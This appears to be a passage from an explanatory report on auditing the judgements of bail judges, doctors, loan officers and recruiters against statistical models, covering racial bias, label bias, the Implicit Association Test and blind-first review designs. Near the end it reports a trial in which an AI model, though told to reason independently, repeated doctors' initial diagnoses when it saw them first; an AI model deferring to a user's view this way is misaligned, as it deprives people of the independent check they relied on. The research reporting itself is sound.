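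Suppose a judge releases some of the riskiest tenth of defendants, and 45% of those released miss court. She also detains some of the safest tenth, and at most 30% of those detained would have missed court. This implies that she accepts some risks of 45% or more but refuses some of 30% or less. If the two groups are alike in everything she may care about besides risk, no single standard explains both decisions. Private information doesn't explain them either, because if she had used it well, the people she released would have returned to court more often.

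In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who had made 243,118 decisions between them. Between five and eight judges failed, depending on whether the researchers allowed for judges caring about a defendant's race, age or type of charge. When they counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 16 failed.

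Rambachan reports that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, but the figure covers only the 25 busiest judges, who may differ from the other 240 in the sample. It is a minimum because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted preference or private information could explain, so a judge can pass the test and still predict risk poorly.

The judges who failed had responded too weakly to differences in risk. Their clearest mistakes all concerned defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and their decisions about everyone in between were consistent with accurate predictions. Rambachan estimates that using an algorithm only for these extreme cases would never make outcomes worse and could improve them by up to 20%, on a measure that combines missed court dates and detentions. Replacing the judges completely could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending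 on how one weighs an unnecessary detention against a missed court date.

The clearest mistakes also mostly involved Black defendants. In one version of the test, 12 judges failed before a correction for testing many judges at once, and nine of them made their clearest mistake in cases with Black defendants. In another version, 13 of the 14 judges who failed did so. This could be because mistakes are easier to detect in a group with more cases. The pattern doesn't show that the judges were too harsh, because releasing a very risky Black defendant counts as a mistake too.

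### How much of the racial gap is discrimination?

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied judges in New York, who released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. They asked how much of this gap would remain between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released.

To find out, they needed only the average rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) for each race. Like Angelova and colleagues, they estimated it by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. Because cases were randomly assigned to judges, the same averages apply to every judge's cases.

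In an invented example, a judge has 100 white and 100 Black defendants. The estimated averages imply that 30 of the white and 40 of the Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave | 70, of whom she releases 60 (86%) | 60, of whom she releases 45 (75%) |
| Would commit misconduct | 30, of whom she releases 20 (67%) | 40, of whom she releases 25 (63%) |
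| Everyone | 100, of whom she releases 80 (80%) | 100, of whom she releases 70 (70%) |

The overall gap is 10 points. It is about 11 points among people who would behave and about four among people who wouldn't. Overall, 65% of her defendants would behave, so the weighted average is:

0.65 × 10.7 + 0.35 × 4.2 = 8.4 points

Her decisions therefore have a disparate impact of 8.4 points, and the other 1.6 points reflect the difference in average risk.

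Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate is that disparate impact accounts for 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap in New York as a whole, or 62%. On the same basis, 87% of judges made decisions with some disparate impact. It tended to be larger among stricter judges, judges with fewer Black defendants and judges who were not newly appointed.

When the researchers compared defendants with similar records and charges, the gap fell only from 4.2 points to 3.5. A neutral habit, such as being strict with anyone who has a long record, could therefore explain only a small part of it.

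To find out why, the researchers added a model of how judges think, which requires stronger assumptions. The results indicated both racial bias (including inaccurate stereotypes as well as dislike) and statistical discrimination. Statistical discrimination had two opposing effects. Judges were stricter with Black defendants because their average risk was higher, but judges also had less reliable information about individual Black defendants, which reduced the gap. This is probably because a judge who can't tell defendants apart relies on the average, and the average defendant is safe enough to release.

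This is the strongest evidence of group bias in any of these audits, because it accounts for differences in risk that the files don't show. Its weakness is that it counts arrests as misconduct. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, Black defendants will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and the method will count that as a real difference in risk. Arnold and colleagues accept this limit because they want to isolate what happens at the bail hearing.

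Discrimination at one hearing can also affect the next. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) criticises earlier research for reducing each case to a single prediction, which hides how decisions accumulate. For example, detention before trial affects the chance of a guilty plea, and a conviction then becomes part of the record that a later judge sees. An audit could find that the later judge treats people with similar records alike, but miss the discrimination that shaped those records.

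### The defendant's face

The audits described so far tested suspicions people already had. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used an algorithm to look for influences nobody had thought of. They collected 51,751 cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, and trained a model to predict whether the judge would detain each defendant. One part of the model used only the defendant's mug shot.

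Defendants' photographs strongly predicted whether judges would detain them. Judges detained about 23% of defendants overall, but they jailed the quarter whose faces gave the highest predicted chance of detention 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

Age, sex, race and skin colour did not explain the result, and neither did facial features that psychologists already knew about, such as how trustworthy or dominant someone looks. To find out what the model had detected, the researchers generated pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except in their predicted chance of detention. They asked volunteers to describe the differences, and many mentioned how well groomed the person looked. When the researchers repeated the exercise with grooming held constant,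 volunteers noticed that some faces were heavier or rounder. Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well groomed or had heavier faces.

Judges might be right to use appearance if it predicts crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this by calculating how strongly the face score would have to predict new arrests to justify its effect on detention. The required figure was 1.14, but the actual figure among released defendants was 0.61. To make up the difference, the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among detained defendants as among released ones. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society didn't recognise the pattern, so it is probably not common knowledge in the courts.

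In another experiment, volunteers decided whom to detain using files whose photographs the researchers had altered at random. Like the judges, they were more likely to detain people who looked less well groomed or less heavy-faced. This supports the idea that appearance affects decisions, but the volunteers weren't judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have proved that appearance affects judges' decisions in court.

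According to the paper's abstract, the face accounts for up to half of the *predictable* variation in judges' decisions. But the whole model explained only about 11% of the total variation, and the face alone about 3%. Decisions in individual cases remained mostly unpredictable, even though the averages for different kinds of face were far apart.

The model had no access to the police's written account of the arrest or to anything people said in court. Ludwig and Mullainathan write that researchers can increasingly use arrest reports and court transcripts to model such decisions, and a language model could now process them in bulk. If those documents contained the reasons judges detained certain people, the apparent effect of the face might shrink.

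### Knee X-rays and heart attacks

Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or radiologists may be missing something inside the knee.

To distinguish between the two, researchers used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict how much pain each patient reported, rather than the grade a radiologist would give, and tested it on patients who were not in the training data.

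| Compared patients with the same | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's score also predicted pain among patients of the same race, so the network was not simply detecting race from the image. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from the knee. Patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. Using the network's score instead of the standard grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%.

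The problem probably lies in the grading scale. Doctors developed it decades ago in white British populations, and it may leave out causes of pain that are more common in other groups. A radiologist could apply the scale perfectly and without prejudice and still underestimate Black patients' disease. An audit that used the radiologists' grades as the correct answer would have missed this.

When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained much less of the racial gap, though still more than the standard grade did. The researchers could not establish which features of the knee the network was using. The figures for surgery are a projection, because they didn't observe any surgeon's decisions.

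In the best-known audit of doctors' own judgement, *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied which emergency patients doctors tested for heart attacks. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk, then used patients' outcomes to check whether the doctors or the model had been right when they disagreed.

Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and the tests rarely helped. They also failed to test some high-risk patients, some of whom later suffered serious harm or died. Some shifts ordered tests more often than others, and a natural experiment based on this difference confirmed the pattern.

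Finding both mistakes together helps to identify the cause. If doctors were testing too much because they feared lawsuits or because hospitals earn money from tests, they would have little reason to skip the riskiest patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think the doctors relied on too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. This resembles the bail judges' focus on the current charge. Both groups focused on the most noticeable fact in the file and gave too little weight to others that also predicted the outcome.

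### Loan officers who favoured women

Most audits can show that decision-makers treat a group differently, but not whether they dislike the group or are mistaken about it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, separated these two causes at an Asian company that makes loans of about $450. Its employees decided 311,200 applications without help from AI between January 2015 and September 2017, and approved about 44%.

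The method relies on people who borrow more than once. An employee who wrongly believes that men are bad at repaying should change her mind about a particular man after he repays a loan, but if she simply prefers lending to women, his repayment won't change that. Hu and colleagues therefore built a model in which beliefs change with each borrower's record while preferences stay the same, and estimated the size of each from the approvals.

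They found both kinds of bias, and both favoured women. Women did generally repay better than men, so the employees' belief had some basis. But the approval gap was smaller among repeat borrowers, as one would expect if part of it came from beliefs that experience could correct. In the estimated model, an employee's first impression of a borrower has almost no influence once she has seen how that person handled a loan, so mistaken beliefs mainly harmed men applying for the first time.

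For one month, the company had also approved every applicant as an experiment, so the researchers had repayment records for people employees would normally have refused. They used these records to simulate what would happen without each bias. Among applicants who would repay, women's approval rate was 9.7 percentage points higher than men's. Removing the preference reduced the gap to 6.9 points and increased the company's profits. Removing gender from employees' initial beliefs also reduced the gap and increased profits.

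The separation is reliable only if the model is accurate. Suppose women were easier to contact when a payment was late, and this saved the company money that the data don't show. The model would count the employees' sensible response as a preference for women. Still, the month when every applicant was approved makes this study's simulations more convincing than most.

### Recruiters and hiring managers

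In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the results but could hire whomever they liked. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, the more often they overruled the test, the less time their hires stayed in the job. If managers had overruled the test because they noticed something it missed, those who did so more often should have ended up with better workers.

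This suggests that many managers were biased or mistaken, but it doesn't show whether the cause was bias or error. Hiring friends' children and overrating a firm handshake could produce the same result. The finding also relies on how long workers stayed as the measure of a manager's choices, though a manager might reasonably prefer a brilliant employee who leaves after a year.

The evidence on race comes from fictitious job applications. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 of them to 108 of the largest American employers. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. Discrimination varied widely between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. This is good evidence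 of discrimination by companies but weak evidence about individual recruiters, and it covers only the first reply.

### Group bias, prediction error and inconsistency

None of the results above shows directly whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice. *Man and machine* describes the best indirect evidence, an odd finding from New York that a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves.

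The copy learns the judges' usual habits, including their mistakes and biases, but applies them consistently. If judges had mostly departed from their habits for good reasons, such as something they learned at the hearing, the copy should have done worse than they did. It did better, so many of their departures were probably noise.

Judges also differ from one another. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) examined bail records in which some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others just 50%. Nearly every judge could have released more people, with fewer missed court dates, by following a statistical rule. A simple points score did almost as well as a complex model, so much of the benefit may come from consistency rather than sophisticated prediction.

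A person can be consistent and still wrong. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research on UK bail decisions, which found that a few cues, always considered in the same order, described how the decisions were made. Someone who decides this way will treat similar cases alike, but will make the same mistake whenever an important fact isn't among the cues.

The findings can be sorted as follows.

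| Decision | Group bias | General prediction error | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in New York | Black defendants released less often than white defendants who would behave the same way | Too much weight on the charge, too little on the record | A copy of the judges beats the judges |
| Detention in Mecklenburg County | Race doesn't explain the effect of the face | Appearance probably gets too much weight | Most variation remains unpredictable |
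| Knee X-rays | The standard scale misses causes of Black patients' pain | The scale predicts pain poorly for everyone | Not tested |
| Heart attack tests | Not the main question | Too many tests at low risk, too few at high risk | Shifts differ in how often they test |
| Small loans | Preference for women | Mistaken beliefs about men, which are also a group bias | Not tested |
| Hiring | Fewer replies to Black names | Overruling a test leads to shorter stays | Companies differ widely |

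The evidence is broadest for prediction error, which appears in every profession here. The evidence of group bias is strong for New York's judges and large American employers, but the direction of the bias depends on the setting, as the loan results show. Inconsistency is probably common too, but few of these studies were designed to measure it.

Correcting one problem doesn't necessarily correct the others. Arnold and colleagues simulated quotas that would make judges release Black and white defendants at equal rates after allowing for risk. Applying them to the most discriminatory judges reduced disparate impact by 36%, and applying them to all judges almost eliminated it. But a quota controls only how many people a judge releases from each group, so a judge could meet it and still jail the wrong people. An algorithm can rank defendants more accurately than judges do, but researchers who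 applied similar methods to a sophisticated algorithm for New York bail found that it also discriminated against Black defendants, although its training data did not include race.

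## Does disagreement with a model prove implicit bias?

Disagreement with a model doesn't prove that an expert is biased, and it is even weaker evidence that a bias is unconscious. Suppose the bank's model recommends approving 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, all with an 8% risk of default. A loan officer refuses five in group A and 15 in group B. Prejudice could explain the difference, but so could something she knows, another goal she has, or a fault in the model or the audit. An auditor can test each explanation, and the results can count for or against the officer.

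### The expert may know something the model doesn't

The officer might say that the extra refusals in group B came from things she noticed in interviews. Any expert can say this, so the auditor needs to check whether the extra information was useful. Comparing her accuracy with the model's isn't enough. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, point out that an expert can predict worse than a model overall and still know something that no model could learn from the same data. For example, an officer might judge incomes badly but be very good at spotting forged payslips.

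Their test asks whether an expert can tell apart people who look identical on file. For doctors deciding whom to admit to hospital, it works as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose records match, or nearly match, on everything the model uses.
2. Count the mistakes in the doctors' real decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions.
4. Count the mistakes again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and note how often the shuffled decisions do better than the real ones.

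If the doctors used only the recorded facts plus guesswork, swapping decisions between patients with identical records wouldn't matter, and the real decisions would do about as well as the shuffled ones. The test's null hypothesis is that the decision and the outcome are independent once we know the recorded facts. If the real decisions beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors were probably also using information that wasn't in the records.

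Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days.

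The doctors admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% had a serious outcome, and they were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical entries, swapping the decisions within each pair would have added mistakes in 42 pairs, removed them in two and made no difference in the rest. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 1,000 tries, so the doctors evidently knew something that the score leaves out. For example, they may have asked about blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse.

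The 42 pairs may make the doctors' decisions look slightly better than they were. A patient who went home could have an urgent procedure on record only if she came back, so admitted patients had more ways to count as serious cases. Specialists, rather than the emergency doctors, decided on those procedures, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Passing the test would not prove that our loan officer is unbiased either. She could be good at spotting forged payslips and still hold group B to a stricter standard. The bank should therefore run the test separately for each group. It should first lend to some of the people she refused, to see how they repay. If her decisions contain extra information about group A but not about group B, her explanation doesn't account for the refusals that prompted the audit.

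### The expert may have other aims

The emergency doctors' 55% accuracy also reflects their priorities. Out of 1,000 patients, they would miss about four serious cases and admit about 440 people unnecessarily. The most accurate rule that Alur and colleagues tried, admitting only patients who score above 7, would miss about 113 serious cases and admit about 93 people unnecessarily. The rule makes less than half as many mistakes in total, but the doctors' approach is better if missing a serious case is more than about three times as harmful as an unnecessary admission.

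Sometimes the model leaves out one of the experts' aims. The model at the Pennsylvania child welfare hotline predicts whether an investigation would lead to the child's removal from home, but the staff look for any child at risk, including children whose families could manage with support. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, found cases that the staff treated as high risk but that models trained to predict removal did not. An auditor who counted every investigation without a removal as a mistake would wrongly fault staff for looking into risks that fall short of removal. In some of these cases, the social worker's visit may be the reason removal was unnecessary.

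Experts can excuse almost anything by saying they had other aims, as Rambachan's work on bail judges showed, so the organisation should write down its legitimate aims before it sees the results. The auditor can then measure those aims and check whether the gap remains. If the officer says she wants to protect people from debts that would make their lives miserable, she should be just as protective of group A applicants with the same income and debts. If she isn't, her aim doesn't explain the gap.

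### The model may predict the wrong thing

*Label bias* is error that arises when the outcome a model predicts is a distorted measure of what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year as a substitute for how ill the patient would be. It did not use race as an input.

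Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggested several reasons for the lower spending, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and distrust of the health system. They estimated that removing the gap in health at each score would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

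Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had instead picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%. In that case, an auditor who took the cost score as the truth would have seen doctors choosing Black patients over white patients with the same score, and might have accused them of favouritism even though they had correctly identified who was ill.

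The auditor can check the choice of outcome by retraining the model to predict a different one, as with the data-entry firm. When Obermeyer and colleagues did this, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted total cost, 21.0% if it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions. If an expert's apparent bias disappears or reverses when the model predicts another reasonable outcome, it is too early to accuse her of bias.

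Label bias can also be reduced. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients, and a new target that combined health with cost reduced the racial bias by 84%. But this depends on having a better measure. Repayment tracks what a bank cares about more closely than cost tracks illness, but it isn't a neutral measure of an applicant's reliability. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) notes that employers who discriminate against disabled people also make it harder for them to repay loans. The bank's default figures could be accurate and still reflect that discrimination.

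### The experts may share the bias

A model trained on experts' past decisions can hide a bias that they all share. It can also make a fair expert look biased. Suppose nine of the bank's ten loan officers hold group B to a stricter standard, and the bank trains a model to imitate their decisions. The tenth officer treats the groups alike, but compared with the model she will seem to favour group B.

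De-Arteaga and colleagues tested when a model picks up this kind of bias. Their method treats agreement between experts as a sign that they are right. It trains a model to predict the experts' decisions and looks for cases where one decision has a predicted probability of at least 95%. It then estimates how the prediction would change if each expert's past cases counted slightly more, and discards cases where one or two experts are responsible for the apparent agreement. A final model learns from the experts' decisions in the remaining cases and from the observed outcomes in all others.

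The researchers tried the method on real emergency patients' vital signs, with 20 simulated experts deciding who needed priority. They gave the experts various prejudices that led them to turn away women who needed care. They scored each model by the chance that it ranked a random patient who needed priority above a random patient who didn't, so guessing would score 50%. A model trained only on outcomes scored 79.5%.

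| Simulated prejudice | Model trained on experts' decisions | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away all women | 66.9% | 81.6% |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 61.2% | 80.7% |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 61.5% | 80.1% |
| All experts turn away all women | 54.4% | 60.2% |

The combined method handled the first three prejudices because the experts did not agree closely enough for it to learn from them. When every expert turned away every woman, it learned their prejudice as if it were expertise and did much worse than the model that did not learn from the experts.

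A large change in who gets selected can be a warning sign. Compared with the outcome-only model, the combined method shifted the gap between women's and men's selection rates by 59 percentage points in the last case, and by 10 to 21 points in the others. But a shift can also mean the experts are correcting a bad target, as doctors could have done with the cost score. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that, without further assumptions, no one can tell from records of decisions whether experts share an insight or a mistake. The bank would need evidence not shaped by its own officers, such as repayment records from a random sample of refused applicants.

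### The facts used for comparison may contain discrimination

An audit that compares people with similar records can miss the discrimination that shaped those records, as in the earlier example of successive court hearings. Kusner and Loftus point out that a person's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing, as can a guilty plea made in a plea bargain.

Suppose police record one in four offences by members of group A and one in two by members of group B. Two recorded offences then mean eight actual offences in group A and four in group B. A judge who treats people with the same record alike will pass an audit that compares such people, although she is harsher on group B for the same behaviour. A judge who adjusts for the difference in policing will seem biased against group A in that audit.

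Leaving the criminal record out of the audit isn't a good solution, because the record helps predict risk. Kusner and Loftus recommend stating which factors are assumed to influence which others, including unmeasured factors, and then checking how much the result depends on those assumptions. For example, an auditor could repeat the analysis assuming that police catch group B equally often, 50% more often and twice as often. If the judge's gap remains in all three cases, biased policing is an unlikely explanation. But several accounts of cause and effect can fit the same data, so someone has to use outside knowledge to choose between them.

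The right comparison also depends on whose conduct is in question. An audit of one bail judge can reasonably take defendants' criminal records as given, because she didn't create them, but an audit of the whole justice system can't, since its police and courts produced those records.

### Is the bias implicit?

Suppose the loan officer's gap remains after all these tests. She may dislike group B and know it. Like Frank in the earlier example, she may believe in equal treatment but judge group B's files more harshly. Or she may be following a manager's unwritten instruction. The bank's records would look the same in each case. Sending her matched files with different names would show that the name changed her decision, but not whether she was aware of it.

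Psychologists have tried to measure the less deliberate part of bias separately, most often with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In a common version, people use two keys to sort faces and words as quickly as they can. In one round, Black faces and unpleasant words share a key, and in another, white faces and unpleasant words do. Someone who is faster in the first round gets a score that researchers interpret as an automatic preference for white people. A high score doesn't show that the person is unaware of that preference.

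If the IAT measures a cause of discrimination, people with higher scores should discriminate more. Researchers express the strength of such a link as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Estimates have fallen over time:

- The first large meta-analysis, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), put the average at 0.27 across many topics. For behaviour between Black and white people, the IAT predicted better than questionnaires did.
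- Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, looked only at race and ethnicity. They covered six kinds of response, ranging from how people treat each other to policy preferences and brain activity, and found an average of about 0.14.
- A later meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues found 0.10.

Some of the difference arises because the 2009 team mostly counted results where theory predicted a link, while Oswald and colleagues also counted many where it did not.

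A correlation of 0.14 is nearly useless for judging an individual. If the IAT scores and levels of discrimination of 100 loan officers both followed bell curves, about 27 of the 50 officers with the highest scores would discriminate more than the typical officer, compared with 25 if scores were unrelated to discrimination.

Defenders of the test reply that small effects add up. If implicit bias lowered a group's chance of approval from 60% to 58%, that group would lose 2,000 loans in every 100,000 applications. This gives a large lender good reason to care about small biases, but the argument assumes that refusals are caused by whatever the IAT measures. Replication Index, a blog critical of the IAT research, objects that a correlation doesn't establish this. In their reply to the defenders, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and colleagues describe the effects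 as small and of unknown significance for society.

Experiments can test more directly whether automatic associations cause discrimination, because if they do, reducing them should reduce discrimination. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Several procedures changed people's scores on the IAT and similar tests, usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Most had trivial effects on behaviour. In the 63 samples with enough data, the researchers found no evidence that changes in the scores led to changes in behaviour. Forscher said the research was not ready to inform public policy, according to Neuroscience News' *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior*.

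This result is weaker evidence against implicit bias than it may seem. If a procedure moves people's scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and scores affect behaviour as strongly as a correlation of 0.10 would imply, behaviour would change by only 0.023 standard deviations, which these studies could easily miss. Most samples were also entirely university students, and few studies followed people beyond a single session. The result does count against the hope that a short exercise to improve an officer's IAT score will make her decisions fairer.

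Later reviews disagree about how useful the tests are. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, an editorial introducing a collection of research, concludes that the IAT predicts behaviour weakly and adds almost nothing to what people say about themselves. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* (2026) argues that the criticisms don't invalidate such measures, but that findings from a single session are preliminary. It suggests asking whether the test resembles the real decision, for example in time pressure and ambiguity. A bail judge with five minutes per case plausibly works under similar conditions. Forscher and colleagues looked for a similar pattern, but found that neither deliberateness nor impulsiveness explained why procedures changed test scores more than they changed behaviour, though they had to judge this from sparse descriptions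 of the original studies.

Unconscious bias may be common even if the measures of it are poor, but without a reliable measure an auditor can't reliably identify it in a particular officer. She can still report that the officer treats group B more strictly, without using the word "implicit", and the bank will know what to correct.

### What an audit can support

The table lists claims an auditor might make about the loan officer, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to establish. An auditor doesn't have to prove them in order. For example, an experiment with matched files can show, without repayment data, that group membership affects decisions. Such an experiment may underestimate the effect, because few aspects of discrimination are as easy to test as a name, as Kusner and Loftus note.

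| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity: she approves group B less often | Her decisions, counted by group | The cause, which may have nothing to do with her |
| Error: a different choice of applicants would have served the bank's aims better | A sound measure of those aims, with outcomes for some refused applicants | Whether the errors come from group bias, other misjudgements or noise |
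| Unequal thresholds: she refuses group B at a lower risk than group A | Estimates of risk for people near her threshold in each group | Whether she reacts to the group or to something correlated with it, and whether the measure of risk is itself biased |
| Causal effect of group membership: the same applicant would have done better as a member of group A | Test files that differ only in a signal of group membership | Whether she reacts to the group or to something else the signal suggests, such as social class, and whether she knows it |
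| Unconscious cause: she doesn't intend or notice the effect | Evidence about her state of mind, which neither her decisions nor an IAT score can reliably provide | Nearly everything, even if all the other claims are true |

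## Do experts change when a model challenges them?

Suppose the bank has good evidence that one of its loan officers refuses group B applicants at a lower level of risk than group A applicants. It can show her the evidence and hope that she decides differently. Basketball referees and Italian teachers seem to have become fairer after learning about this kind of bias, but American bail judges who saw their own figures apparently did not. The effect may depend largely on when experts are challenged and what they can do in response.

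### Ways to challenge an expert

The bank could send each officer a report every six months of her approval rates and her borrowers' default rates by group. The report can reveal a pattern that no single file shows. But she gets it after she has decided the applications, and she can't tell from it which refusals were wrong.

An alert reaches the reviewer while she can still change her decision. If she is about to refuse someone the model would approve, the software prompts her to look again. If she and the model disagree on a tenth of her 200 daily files, she gets 20 alerts a day, which is manageable. But if she saw the model's score before making up her mind, it may have influenced her decisions on the other 180 files.

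Under a *blind-first* design, an expert must record her own decision before she sees the model's. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), nine eye doctors worked this way on 100 written cases. They wrote down their three most likely diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment, then read the answer from an AI system called AMIE and revised their own where they saw fit.

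The bank could also refer disputed files to another person, which works with either an alert or a blind-first design.

### One disputed application

Imagine that a group B applicant asks for €8,000. He was out of work for six months last year and has had a steady job since. With a blind-first design, the bank would handle his application as follows:

1. The officer reads the file without a score. She estimates a 15% risk of default, chooses "refuse" and gives the gap in employment as her reason. The software locks this answer.
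2. The model calculates a risk of 8% without using her answer. This is below the bank's threshold of 10%, so it recommends approval.
3. The software shows her both answers and the main reason they differ. Past borrowers with a similar gap who had since found work defaulted only slightly more often than other borrowers.
4. She looks for a fact that could settle the matter. A phone call might reveal that he left work to care for his father and now has a permanent contract, or that his current job ends next month.
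5. She records a final decision with her reason. If she still wants to refuse, a second officer reviews the file without knowing the applicant's group or which of the two answers came from the model.

The bank keeps her first and final answers. Over a year, the first answers show how she judges applicants on her own, and the changes show how the model affects her. Suppose she treats the groups alike in her first answers, but after a challenge she reverses 40% of her refusals in group A and only 10% in group B. If the challenges were equally sound, she is giving group A a second chance more often than group B. If the bank kept only her final decisions, it couldn't tell at which stage the gap appeared.

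To limit the extra time this takes, the bank could use the design for a random sample of applications.

The second opinion also has to be independent of the first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, doctors and an AI assessed the same cases, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The AI gave its opinion first in one version and second in the other. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later check of 58 cases. Although the researchers had instructed the AI to reason independently, its answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, but in only 3% when it went first.

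A language model that has read the doctor's opinion may therefore repeat it instead of challenging it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) prints a set of instructions in which the AI first asks whether the doctor wants to share her assessment. If she declines, it ranks the possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, suggests up to seven next steps, and only then invites her to paste in her reasoning. A blind-first design should always have the AI give its ranking and next steps before it sees the doctor's assessment. A credit-scoring model is easier to keep independent, since the bank can leave the officer's opinion out of the model's inputs.

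Working with the AI did help the doctors. Everett and colleagues report that doctors were 85% accurate when the AI answered first and 82% accurate when they answered first, compared with 75% for doctors using traditional resources. With only 70 clinicians, the three-point gap is weak evidence for either order, and the trial doesn't show that answering first makes doctors more accurate. The better argument for having doctors answer first is that the hospital gets a record of what they think without the AI.

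### Referees, teachers and judges

In May 2007 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a study by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers, which found that referees in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, called more fouls on players of a race other than their own. LeBron James and Kobe Bryant commented on the study, so the referees almost certainly heard about it.

Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, compared the four seasons before the publicity with the four after it. Before the publicity, players received 0.23 more fouls per 48 minutes, or about 5% more, from a crew entirely of the other race than from a crew of their own race. Afterwards the difference was almost exactly zero. The fall is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.48 to a rise of 0.02.

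Pope and colleagues found little sign that the league was responsible for the change. The referees who left were no more biased than those who stayed, mixed-race crews did not become more common after 2007, and league officials denied discussing the study with referees or changing their training. The researchers therefore thought individual referees had probably corrected themselves. The later journal version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious and adds that players may have adjusted or that referees may have felt institutional pressure. Another possible cause is a betting scandal involving the referee Tim Donaghy, which broke two months after the story and put every official under suspicion. The study can't separate these causes because it had no comparison group.

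The evidence from teachers is stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment. In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues gave 533 maths and literature teachers in 65 Italian middle schools a version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) that used immigrant and native names. The researchers offered teachers their results by email, in half the schools just before the teachers set their January grades and in the other half just after. Teachers usually set these grades by averaging earlier marks, and they can round the average up or down.

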